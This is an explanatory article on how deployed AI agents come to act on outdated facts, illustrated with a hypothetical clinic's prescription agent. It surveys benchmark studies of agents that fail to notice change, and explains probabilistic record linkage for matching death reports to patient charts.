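# Stale beliefs in deployed AI agents and how to detect them

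## What a stale belief is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, such as looking up records, sending messages or changing files. It works from facts that somebody recorded earlier, such as a patient's address, the policy that applies or the settings a server needs. Some of these facts change without the agent being told. A stale belief is one that was true when it formed but is no longer true.

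A public example comes from March 2026, when Amazon's online shop had several outages within a week. In one of them, according to Amazon, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company says it has since updated its internal guidance.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to that week's outages. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, cited a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" over recent months. The newspaper reported that the note also required senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the newspaper as also reporting that the reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared from the document by the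 time of the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rule. It calls the cause of even the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, finds this a poor defence because, by Amazon's own account, the tool read old documents and gave bad advice, and nothing stopped the result from spreading.

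Quinn and Amazon mostly agree on the sequence of events but disagree about which event to call the cause. It is less clear how much damage the old wiki page did. Roytburg's headline ties it to the crash of the retail site, but Amazon has not said which outage it meant. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the company at first blamed the longest outage, which lasted nearly six hours, on "a software code deployment". In Amazon's account, too, a person received the advice and acted on it, whereas many agents now act without a person involved.

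### Beliefs and their dates

An agent at a hypothetical medical clinic messages patients about appointments and refills their prescriptions. For each refill, it looks up the patient, checks that the prescription is still current and sends an order to a pharmacy. To refill Mr Doyle's prescription, the agent has to assume that he is alive, that he lives at the address on file, that his doctor still wants him on the drug and that the clinic's refill policy has not changed. Each of these is a world-state belief, a stored or assumed fact about the outside world that an agent acts on. Calling it a belief does not imply that the agent has an inner life. A belief can be a row in a database or something no one ever wrote down. For example, clinics do not usually enter "alive" in a chart, but the agent assumes Mr Doyle is alive because no entry contradicts it.

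Any such belief has an observation time, when somebody last confirmed the fact, and a valid time, the period during which the fact is true. Suppose Mr Doyle last came to the clinic on 3 March and died on 10 June. The clinic's belief that he is alive has an observation time of 3 March and a valid time that ended on 10 June. The belief is stale from that day, whether or not anyone at the clinic knows he has died. The clinic can record the observation time, but it cannot know when the valid time ended until a report arrives, which may happen late or never.

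The date on a copy is a third thing, and people easily mistake it for the observation time. If the clinic copies its patient list into the agent's database every night, the data the agent reads on 1 July is a few hours old, but the last sighting of Mr Doyle is still almost four months old. Similarly, the tool at Amazon may have opened the wiki page seconds before it gave its advice, but the observation time was when someone had last compared the page with the system it described.

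### Telling a stale answer from a wrong one

An agent can be wrong about Mr Doyle for reasons that have nothing to do with change, and the remedy differs in each case.

| What went wrong | Example | Was it ever true of him? | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale belief | The chart holds his old address; he moved in May | Yes, until May | Asking him, or reading a source that has the move |
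| Fact that was never true | A clerk typed house number 41 for 14 | No | Correcting the entry; a fresh copy only repeats it |
| Record attached to the wrong person | Another Mr Doyle's death notice sits in his chart | No, though it is true of someone else | Comparing birth dates and addresses again |
| Reasoning error | The chart shows two refills left; the agent concludes that none remain | No | A better model, or a check on its conclusions; the data is fine |

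*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) lets a program test for part of this distinction. It simulates a company whose software licences, staff and prices change from day to day, and logs every change in a ledger. From the ledger, a program can work out the right answer to a question for any past moment. When an agent's answer is wrong at the time of the question, the program checks whether it would have been right when the agent's data last came from its source. If so, *ChurnBench* classes the mistake as a freshness error, and otherwise as a reasoning error. When an answer draws on several pieces of data, the program uses the earliest retrieval date.

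Suppose the clinic's agent has a copy of Mr Doyle's record from 1 April, and he switches pharmacies on 10 April. If someone asks on 20 April which pharmacy he uses and the agent names the one he used on 1 April, it commits a freshness error. Naming a pharmacy he left two years ago would not be a freshness error, because that answer was already wrong on 1 April and the age of the copy cannot explain it.

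Singh and colleagues argue that freshness errors need different repairs from other errors, anticipating the objection that they are just ordinary errors with a date attached. An answer that used to be true points to a problem in the data supply, which more frequent refreshing can fix. Refreshing will not help if the answer was never true, because that points to a problem in the model.

That reply holds for their simulated company, where the original sources always match the world exactly, but a clinic's sources sometimes do not. On 1 July the agent reads the previous night's copy of the chart and concludes that Mr Doyle is alive. That was false both on 1 July and the night before, so the test would classify it as a reasoning error, even though the agent reasoned correctly from a chart that was itself out of date. A freshness error therefore covers only staleness that arises between a source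 and the agent. To catch staleness in the source itself, the second date has to be the observation time, 3 March, instead of the date of the copy. Typing mistakes and misfiled records would also be classified as reasoning errors, since they match the world at neither date.

An agent may also combine facts retrieved on different dates, such as Mr Doyle's address from three weeks ago and his insurance plan from yesterday. Each was correct when retrieved, but he may never have had that address and that plan at the same time. If so, the combined answer is wrong for both dates and counts as a reasoning error, even though both parts came from accurate data.

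A belief can also go stale without making the answer wrong. If Mr Doyle moves two streets away and keeps his pharmacy, the agent still sends the order to the correct place. Counts of freshness errors therefore understate how much of an agent's data is out of date. The test also needs a full record of what was true and when, which is available in a simulation but not in a clinic. It can be used to grade past answers but not to warn an agent that is about to act.

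### Where an agent's beliefs sit

Some beliefs sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. If a health authority withdraws a dosing guideline after training ends, the weights still contain it. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign because it stays closely related in meaning to the question. The withdrawn guideline, for example, still covers dosing for the right drug, even though it is out of date.

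Others are in the current context, the text that the model works from during a task: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its look-ups. Each result shows the source as it was at the time of the look-up. An agent that reads the appointment calendar at 9:00 and books a slot at 9:20 is relying on the 9:00 calendar. This rarely matters in a short task, but some agents work on one task for hours or days, which gives their early results more time to go out of date.

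An agent's long-term memory holds the notes it keeps from one session to the next. Adding a newer note doesn't necessarily remove the older one, and the agent may still use the older one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two language models sets of four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. Each set included the newest statement of the fact in question. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% (33 of 74 questions) for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In every new mistake, the model gave the old value.

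Both are small models by current standards, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the best ones. The test facts are also odd. In one of them, the "update" names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the outdated value is the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. Because the old value often matched what the models had learned in training, the experiment cannot separate the influence of an old note from the influence of training. In a clinic, usually only the old note would have an influence, since no model learned Mr Doyle's address in training.

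A memory can also go out of date when no newer version of it has been stored. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit conflict" for cases where a later observation makes an earlier memory false without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a patient who mentions a new job in another city has probably moved, even if the message contains no address. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) also includes permissions, commitments and policies that still govern an agent's behaviour after they have lapsed. If Mr Doyle once allowed his daughter to discuss his prescriptions and later withdrew his consent, an agent with only the first note will keep discussing them with her.

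Caches are copies that a system keeps because reading the original each time would be slow or costly. Search indexes and precomputed totals are similar. All of them go out of date when the original changes and the copy isn't updated. Singh and colleagues describe an index from January being used to answer a question about March. In their experiment, how often a system refreshed such copies mattered more than how long ago it first built them. Totals are awkward to correct because they contain no single fact to replace. If last Tuesday the clinic counted its patients due for a flu vaccination, correcting Mr Doyle's entry today doesn't change that count.

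Finally, an agent relies on registers and documents that other people maintain, such as death registers, insurers' lists, pharmacy directories and a company wiki. These become outdated when nobody reports a change or when the report takes time to reach them. Rereading the source fixes an old cache, but if the source itself was never updated, the agent just gets the same outdated information again. The same assumption can also underlie records in several of these places. Mr Doyle's chart, the agent's note that he prefers morning calls and a reminder queued for next week all assume that he is alive.

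### Two opposite mistakes

If the agent treats Mr Doyle as alive after his death, it sends reminders to his phone, where his widow reads them, which distresses the family. It also orders tablets that nobody will take, and most of the financial loss falls on his insurer or family, whoever pays for them. The clinic loses some goodwill and the time set aside for an unused appointment. The mistake can repeat every month, but it has a fair chance of being discovered because somebody may reply to any of the messages.

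If the agent treats the patient as dead while he is alive, it cancels his appointments and stops his refills. Nearly all of the harm falls on him, and it can be grave if he depends on insulin or seizure medication. The mistake also tends to be hard to detect, because the agent stops contacting him, and contact was the easiest way to find out he was alive. He may not learn of the mistake until the pharmacy has no refill for him.

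The second mistake, believing that a living patient has died, is not a stale belief because it was never true. It usually arises because someone filed a false report or attached a true one to the wrong person. Efforts to remove stale beliefs can also produce it. A clinic that acts on every hint of a death will eventually cut off a living patient, while one that waits for a death certificate will send more widows reminders meant for their dead husbands. The clinic can reduce both risks by requiring different amounts of evidence for different actions. A rumour is enough to hold back a reminder for two days, since the delay does little harm and gives staff time to telephone. Ending a prescription should require stronger evidence, because a patient who is still alive may need the medicine.

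### What detection requires

The agent or the people who run it first need a reason to suspect a change, such as a returned letter, two uncollected refills, or the months since the last observation. Then they need evidence, from a call to the household or a search of a death register. The evidence must rest on a more recent observation than the belief being tested, so a new copy of the old chart is not enough.

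The clinic must then match a report of a death to the right record. If the register lists a Mr Doyle with the same first name but a birth date one digit off, the entry may be for the patient, with a typing error in the date, or for a stranger. A wrong decision leads to one of the two mistakes above. Once the clinic has correctly matched the report, it has to update the chart and everything that depends on it, including the standing refill, the queued reminders, next month's appointment and last Tuesday's vaccination count.

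The last step is to check again just before acting. The agent may prepare a refill for Mr Doyle on Monday, when every fact behind it is true, and send it on Thursday. If he died on Tuesday and his daughter called the clinic on Wednesday, the chart is correct by Thursday morning, but the order still goes out unless something checks it against the chart first.

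## Why AI agents fail to notice change on their own

An agent or person has to suspect that a belief is stale before checking it. A receptionist at the clinic often does so without trying. She knows that spring has turned into summer, and when a patient mentions a job in another city, she wonders whether he still wants his tablets sent to the old pharmacy. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents do the same, mostly in simulated settings. They have found that agents often fail, and have traced the failures to different steps, from reading a clock to changing a plan.

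### Misjudging elapsed time

A language model works from text and has no sense of the time between messages. Suppose the clinic's agent looks up Mr Doyle's pharmacy, and a nurse later asks which one he uses. The model reads the same text whether she asks three minutes or three months after the look-up, unless the software around the model adds a date. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model also cannot tell how long its own answer is taking, even when the software supplies timestamps.

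Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, call this "temporal blindness" and measure it with a test named TicToc. In each conversation, an assistant has already looked something up with a tool when the user asks a related question. The assistant can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. Of the 76 scenarios, 29 concern facts that change slowly, such as airline baggage rules, 25 concern facts like cinema showtimes, and 22 concern facts that change within seconds or minutes, such as stock orders. The researchers made three versions of each of their 1,864 conversations, differing only in the time that passes before the last question. The typical gaps were three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing facts, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest-changing ones.

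Nobody can check whether the baggage rules in an invented conversation have changed, so the researchers asked people what the assistant should do. At least five students or crowd workers judged each version, choosing between a direct answer and a new tool call, with two further options for those who were unsure. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the annotators gave a confident verdict. A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 50%.

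The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with a timestamp on every message. For most models, timestamps increased tool calls in general, even where people thought a new call was pointless. Stating the elapsed time ("2 minutes passed") instead of leaving models to calculate it made no difference for most of them and added at most four points for the rest. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. They may be using the number of messages to estimate how much time has passed.

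Cheng and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. A longer instruction, with worked examples of when to repeat a call, clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Training with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred of two responses, worked much better. After training on 50 of the scenarios, all five small open models they tried improved greatly on the other 26.

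Training can therefore reduce temporal blindness, at least in small models. But the models learned to match people's opinions about when to check again, and people can be wrong about how quickly facts go out of date. The researchers also discarded nearly half of the versions because the annotators were unsure or disagreed, and a deployed agent will meet many such cases.

TicToc tested models that have since been superseded, including GPT-4o and o3. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on a related problem. In one of its synthetic Chinese-language conversations, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant saves a note that she should fast beforehand. On 5 June she returns and asks how to plan her evening. The agents reliably used a clock tool, but many still told users to prepare for past appointments,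 sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the date had passed.

When the researchers added a line stating that the date had passed, this error disappeared. But agents often made a different error instead, assuming that the user had attended the appointment when there was no record of it. If Mr Doyle had a blood test booked for 6 May, an agent that reads the booking in June should ask whether he went.

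Stating the elapsed time barely helped in TicToc, and the results of the two experiments probably differ because their statements leave the model different amounts to work out. A model told that "three months passed" must still judge whether that is a long time for a pharmacy choice, while "the appointment date has passed" requires no such judgement. A clinic's software can easily produce statements of the second kind for appointments and for prescriptions with an end date, but not for Mr Doyle's address, because nobody recorded in advance the day he would move.

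### Missing what a new fact implies

Sometimes the agent does receive evidence of a change, but only indirectly. Chao and colleagues test this in *STALE* with 400 scenarios. Each contains two implicitly conflicting remarks by the same user, far apart in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The scenarios contain two kinds of conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks are about the same fact. For example, a user who said she lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later remark is about something else but affects the older belief. For example, a user who cycles to work every day reports a broken leg. Advice about cycling to work no longer suits him, even though he said nothing about his commute.

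Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. The table gives the scores for three of the models, first on co-referential conflicts and then on propagated conflicts.

| Type of question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old belief holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% / 69% | 76% / 42% | 35% / 9% |
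| Takes the old belief for granted | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% / 14% | 4% / 3.5% | 2% / 2% |
| Depends on the belief without mentioning it | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% / 55% | 39% / 23% | 29% / 17% |
| Overall | | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any existing system in the test. It recognised 92% of the outdated beliefs in co-referential conflicts when asked about them directly, but failed 70% of the time when the question took the same beliefs for granted. This is worrying for a clinic because staff requests are full of assumptions. For example, a nurse who writes "send Mr Doyle's refill to his usual pharmacy" is assuming that he still uses it.

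The researchers examined where one memory system, LightMem, failed. For the first two types of question, it retrieved the newer remark 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those that assumed the old belief. The problem started when the newer remark arrived. LightMem compared it with the three most similar notes in its memory, which included the outdated note in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for updating, so the old and new versions both stayed in memory. Chao and colleagues propose a memory design, CUPMEM, that resolves such conflicts when a new remark arrives. It scored 68.0% overall.

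In other systems, the relevant note never reaches the model. *Keep It InMind* (2026) reports that most of the memory systems it covers could repeat a stored fact almost perfectly on request, even after 38 later sessions. When a request depended on the fact only indirectly, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of runs. One system could recall a user's tree-nut allergy but still recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A clinic could be misled in the same way if staff test the agent by asking whether Mr Doyle has moved. The agent may answer correctly but then fail to account for the move when it orders his tablets.

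Asking an agent to reconsider its answer may not help it notice that a memory is outdated. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested this by asking "Are you sure?" after an answer. In tasks where the agent had to choose a valid memory over an outdated one, performance fell in every setting. The paper concludes that the question reinforces whatever answer the memory has already shaped. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the question provides no new evidence.

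*STALE* has weaknesses as a guide to what agents should do. In one of its propagated conflicts, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in the desert would explain the scorpion equally well. An agent that changed a patient's address on such a hint could easily make a correct record wrong, so it would do better to ask. Every scenario also contains a conflict, so the scores don't measure how often a system would discard a belief that still holds.

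### Not looking, or looking in the wrong place

In *STALE*, the evidence was always somewhere in the conversation, but many agents have to search for it. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of six real cities, where agents plan outings and journeys using tools for maps, weather, local services and city news. The simulated city changes on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent does. For example, after an agent chooses a restaurant for a group dinner, that restaurant may become unavailable and another may extend its opening hours.

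The researchers prepared 149 tasks in two versions, one where the city stays fixed and one where it changes. Across nine models, average success fell from 19.1% in the fixed city to 5.7% in the changing one. The researchers also ran a version with three of the models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) in which they told the agent about every relevant change.

| What happens during the task | Average success of the three models |
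|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 21.9% |
| The agent receives every relevant change | 16.3% |
| The agent has to discover the relevant changes | 7.2% |
| The agent has to discover them among unrelated changes | 5.4% |

In total, success falls by 16.5 percentage points. More than half of that loss, about nine points, appears when agents have to discover the changes for themselves. Having to use the changes correctly accounts for another five to six points, and having to sort them from unrelated events accounts for about two. Having to discover the changes rather than receive them cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success by 75% but Gemini 3.7 Flash's by 38%.

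The agents' logs help explain the loss. Depending on the model, agents made about 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. After a relevant change, only 20.6% of eligible runs included a query about the affected information. In 31.1% of the runs where the agent had looked up that information before the change, it never did so again. Together, these figures suggest that many agents had never looked up the affected information before it changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 26 queries per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 9, but agents saw fewer than 30% of the relevant changes on average, regardless of how many queries a run contained.

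Agents found every change in 14.1% of runs, and even then they reached a correct final decision less than half the time. In 36.4% of the runs where they found every change, they reported the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision, much like the agents that noted an appointment had passed and still told the user to fast for it.

*LiveGeo* is a hard test even without change, since the best model fails almost three quarters of the matched tasks when the city stays fixed. The agent also has to decide for itself when to move the simulated clock forward and look again. An agent that answers once and stops will do badly on this test. Stopping there would be reasonable in some real jobs, but not for the clinic's agent, which prepares refills days before it sends them.

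An agent can also learn of a change from its own results if its usual actions stop working. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of cases from fields such as healthcare and finance. Each case is a set of numbers, and the agent picks one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the agent can learn it by trying out invented cases, called probes. Partway through, the rule changes without announcement. One factor stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses.

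On the main score, where random choices earn 0% and perfect choices earn 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first of eight models with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after it, and none fully recovered. The agents could see from their results that something had gone wrong. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked them to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, they gave identical descriptions in 36.3% of eligible episodes. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%.

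Agents were better at noticing that one factor had replaced another than that a factor's effect had reversed. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while only 4.1% showed the opposite pattern. A clinic could have the same problem when a guideline that used to favour a drug for older patients starts to advise against it. The drug and the patients' ages still matter, so someone who checks quickly might think nothing has changed.

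The researchers also forced agents to probe more. The average number of distinct probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by two points. When they instead let agents keep the results of past cases in view, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. They infer that agents choose uninformative probes, although they did not measure probe quality directly. What an agent checks therefore seems to matter more than how often it checks. Only Qwen3.8-27B did worse with past results in view. It almost never repeated its old probes in that setting, and the researchers suspect that it was trusting results from before the change.

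### Waiting to be told

If agents don't look for changes, the software around them can notify them. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with email, messages, a calendar, and shopping and taxi apps, and has three notification settings. On the low setting, the agent hears only from its user. The medium setting adds incoming emails and messages, calendar changes by other people, and events such as a cancelled order or ride. The high setting adds everything else, including new products in the shop and new flats for rent. On any setting, the agent can still find a change by opening the right app.

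The published scores come from the medium setting, so they largely measure how agents respond to changes that the phone announces. The instructions often give a further hint. In one "Adaptability" task, the user plans to view a property with a friend and tells the agent what to do if the friend suggests a different property or time. Even so, the best model in the original study, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning, completed only 42.1% of the tasks in this category, and GPT-5 completed 40.4%. Both models have since been superseded, and *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.0% for the newer GPT-5.5 and 56.9% for GLM-5.1.

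Another category of tasks in *Gaia2* has deadlines of a few minutes. For example, the agent might have to order a cab if nobody answers a message within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting completed none of these tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during its thinking, it completed 34.4%, so slowness explains a good part of the failure. GPT-5.5 completed 4.4% with the clock running.

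Some later agents have done better on a different test, though its tasks are too few and too unlike those in *Gaia2* for a direct comparison. In *Words to World* (2026), agents control a simulated smart home that keeps changing while they work. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 8.

Yang and colleagues also tried to train agents to cope with change. They added events to existing tasks, including "loud" ones that the agent hears about, "silent" ones that it has to discover, and partial ones that reveal only some of what happened. Training on 2,095 examples had very uneven effects. On a travel-planning test in which tools change in price or stop working, the smallest model's completion rate rose from 3.0% to 70.3%. On the Adaptability tasks in *Gaia2*, the largest of the three models they trained, still a small one,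 rose from 0% to 2.1%.

The trained models still struggled when a tool returned a wrong result without an error message. Mr Doyle's outdated chart would also reach the clinic's agent without an error message. Changing the notification settings would not help, because the software cannot send an alert about his death until someone reports it.

### What artificial tests can show about deployed agents

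These tests are recent, but many of the models in them already have successors, including GPT-4o and o3 in *TicToc*, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet in *Gaia2*, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *STALE*. The evidence on later models comes mainly from *LiveGeo*, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and *AdaExploreBench*, which tested GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results show that the weakness persisted well into 2026, but not how much it has shrunk, because the tasks are different. Neither test includes the newest releases from the end of the year.

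Low scores can also be misleading. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) examines a memory benchmark on which poor results had been interpreted as an inability to forget outdated facts. It argues that whether a score supports such a conclusion depends on the test questions and the scoring rule. In *LiveGeo*, the agents failed most of the tasks even when nothing changed, so a 5.4% success rate doesn't mean that a deployed agent will mishandle 95% of changes. Comparisons within a test are more trustworthy, because the researchers kept the model and the task the same and varied one thing, such as whether the agent received the news or had to find it.

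The tests are in some respects easier than work in a clinic. Zhou and colleagues ensured that agents could find every relevant change with the tools they had, and the agents in *AdaExploreBench* saw their results after each batch. If the clinic's agent sends a reminder to a dead patient, it may never get any sign of the mistake.

These tests are also unrealistic because they contain far more change than ordinary work does. Suppose the clinic's agent handles 1,000 refills in a month and 5 of them rest on a fact that has changed. If the agent misses 4 of those 5 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 995, staff have about 50 unnecessary calls to make, and some patients may wait for their medicine. A test in which something always changes can estimate the misses but not the false alarms. TicToc does better because a model loses marks for repeating a look-up that people consider unnecessary.

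Finally, researchers usually run every model in the same simple program so that the comparison is fair. A company that deploys an agent can add software that compares dates, flags changes or forces a fresh look-up before an order goes out. For example, the agents in Su and colleagues' experiment had a clock but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding one line, which any calendar program could produce, stopped them from preparing users for appointments that had passed.

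## Matching a report of change to the right record

Mr Doyle died on 10 June. Suppose a death register lists his death by the end of the month. The clinic's agent can't use that entry until a person or a program matches it to his chart. The entry doesn't include the clinic's patient number, and the two files may have no other number in common. The match may then depend on his name, his birth date and a few similar details. Any of these may contain a typing error, have changed since the clinic recorded it, or also belong to somebody else.

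Statisticians call this kind of decision record linkage. A false match attaches one person's death to another person's chart, while a missed match leaves a dead patient listed as alive. The National Center for Health Statistics (2026) links its surveys to an index of US death certificates. Its files include participants who would now be 100 or older and are still presumed alive because no death record matched them. Some may have died abroad, and the index does not cover those deaths. The agency suggests that researchers consider excluding these people from an analysis instead of counting them as alive.

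### From marriage files to a general theory

The standard method goes back to a Canadian project of the 1950s, described in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959). The researchers wanted to follow families in British Columbia to study hereditary disease. For each of 34,138 births in 1955, a computer searched 114,471 marriage records from 1946 to 1955 for the parents' wedding. In about 10% of the true pairs involving live births, the two records disagreed on some detail, such as the spelling of a surname, so a rule requiring every detail to agree would have missed those pairs.

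Newcombe and colleagues instead gave each comparison a weight. Agreement on the husband's birthplace is weak evidence of a match if both records give British Columbia, where most husbands in the files were born, but strong evidence if both give New Zealand. They calculated the weight by comparing how often an agreement occurs in genuine pairs with how often it occurs in accidental pairs. They expressed the result as a base-2 logarithm so that the computer could add up the evidence from different details. On this scale, 4 means odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a match, and 10 means roughly 1,000 to 1.

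They tested the method on about a fifth of the files and estimated that it found 98.3% of the possible links and that 0.7% of the links it made were spurious. Using the couple's stated ages, though they are not very reliable, cut spurious links from 1.2% to about 0.2%. Newcombe and Kennedy developed the same idea in *Record linkage* (1962), arguing that a program can identify a person by combining details that are individually unreliable.

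Ten years after the first paper, Fellegi and Sunter gave the method a mathematical basis in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, such as surname or birth date, their model uses two probabilities. One is m, the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people make typing errors and change their names. The other is u, the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people.

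The effect of an agreement on the odds follows from Bayes' theorem. Before the comparison, the odds of a match are the probability that the records describe the same person divided by the probability that they don't. Agreement happens with chance m in one case and u in the other, so the new odds are:

odds after agreement = odds before × m/u

Disagreement has chance 1 − m for the same person and 1 − u for different people, which gives:

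odds after disagreement = odds before × (1 − m)/(1 − u)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u), a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), and a missing field adds zero. When agreement is more common among true matches than among non-matches, the first value is positive and the second is negative.

### Working out the odds for one patient

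Suppose the register's latest list contains 100,000 deaths, and the clinic puts the chance that Mr Doyle is on it at 2%. The prior odds that a particular entry is his, before anyone compares details, are then 2% divided by 100,000, or 2 in 10 million. The table uses invented but plausible values of m and u.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
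| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | +14.6 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | +1.0 | −5.6 |

If all four fields agree, the weights add up to about 32. The prior odds are about −22 on the same scale, so the total is just under 10, which means odds of somewhat less than 1,000 to 1. Multiplying the exact figures gives posterior odds of about 821 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

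Suppose the patient is a woman who married after her last visit, and the register has her new surname. Her first name, sex and exact date of birth still match. The surname's weight changes from +9.9 to −4.3, which divides the odds by about 19,000. They fall to about 1 to 23, a probability of 4%. The evidence is still strong, since it has raised the probability from 2 in 10 million, but that starting probability was so low that a match remains unlikely.

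The odds also depend on the length of the list. If the register listed a million deaths and the chance that Mr Doyle was among them stayed at 2%, the prior odds would be ten times lower, and full agreement would give odds of only 82 to 1. Newcombe and colleagues likewise expected spurious links in their files to grow in direct proportion to the number of marriages searched.

### Two thresholds with a person in between

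Besides linking or rejecting a pair, Fellegi and Sunter let the program call it a "possible link" and pass it to a person. The user first chooses how often the program may link records of different people and how often it may reject records of the same person. The program then ranks every possible pattern of agreement by its ratio of m to u. It accepts patterns from the top of the ranking until it reaches the limit on false links, and rejects patterns from the bottom until it reaches the limit on missed links. Pairs with the remaining patterns are the possible links.

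Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided than theirs. They wanted few undecided pairs because checking them by hand was expensive, and they doubted that a linkage process that needed a lot of manual checking would be useful.

Their rule does not use prior odds, because each error rate is measured within one kind of pair, either those that belong together or those that don't. It is therefore easy to choose an error rate that sounds tiny but produces more false links than genuine ones. A clinic with 5,000 patients and a list of 100,000 deaths has 500 million pairs to consider. If the program links one in a million of the pairs that don't belong together, it makes about 500 false links. If 2% of the patients have died, only 100 links are genuine.

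Suppose the clinic links records when the probability of a match is above 99% and rejects the link when it is below 1%. Records in full agreement have a 99.9% probability of matching, so the clinic links them. The probability for the woman with the new surname is 4%, so her case goes to a member of staff.

A reviewer who sees only the same fields as the program may not do better than it. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), two people independently judged each of 62,000 pairs of records from Indiana. They disagreed on 3.9% of the pairs, which a third person then decided. Unlike those reviewers, a clinic's staff can telephone the household.

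### Comparing only plausible pairs

Even a small clinic has 500 million pairs of records to compare. Two files of 100,000 records each produce 10 billion pairs, which Fellegi and Sunter considered too many for the largest computers of their day. The usual solution is blocking, where a program compares only records that share some feature and treats all other pairs as non-matches.

Newcombe and colleagues blocked on the surnames of both husband and wife. They converted each name to its Soundex code, which keeps the first letter and turns the next few consonants into digits, so that "Doyle" and "Doyel" get the same code. Nearly 80% of the coded surname pairs occurred only once in the marriage file, so the computer rarely had more than one or two marriages to compare with a birth. But some misspellings changed the code, so the program never compared those true pairs. It missed 1.6% of all links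 this way, far more than it lost by misjudging pairs it did compare. The researchers calculated that two more passes through the files, each ignoring one of the surnames, would reduce the loss to about 0.16%.

In general, blocking can only remove links, so it lowers the number of false matches and raises the number of missed ones. Fellegi and Sunter give formulas for both effects. Blocking on surname would be a poor choice for the woman who married, because the program would never calculate her 4%, and nobody would review her case.

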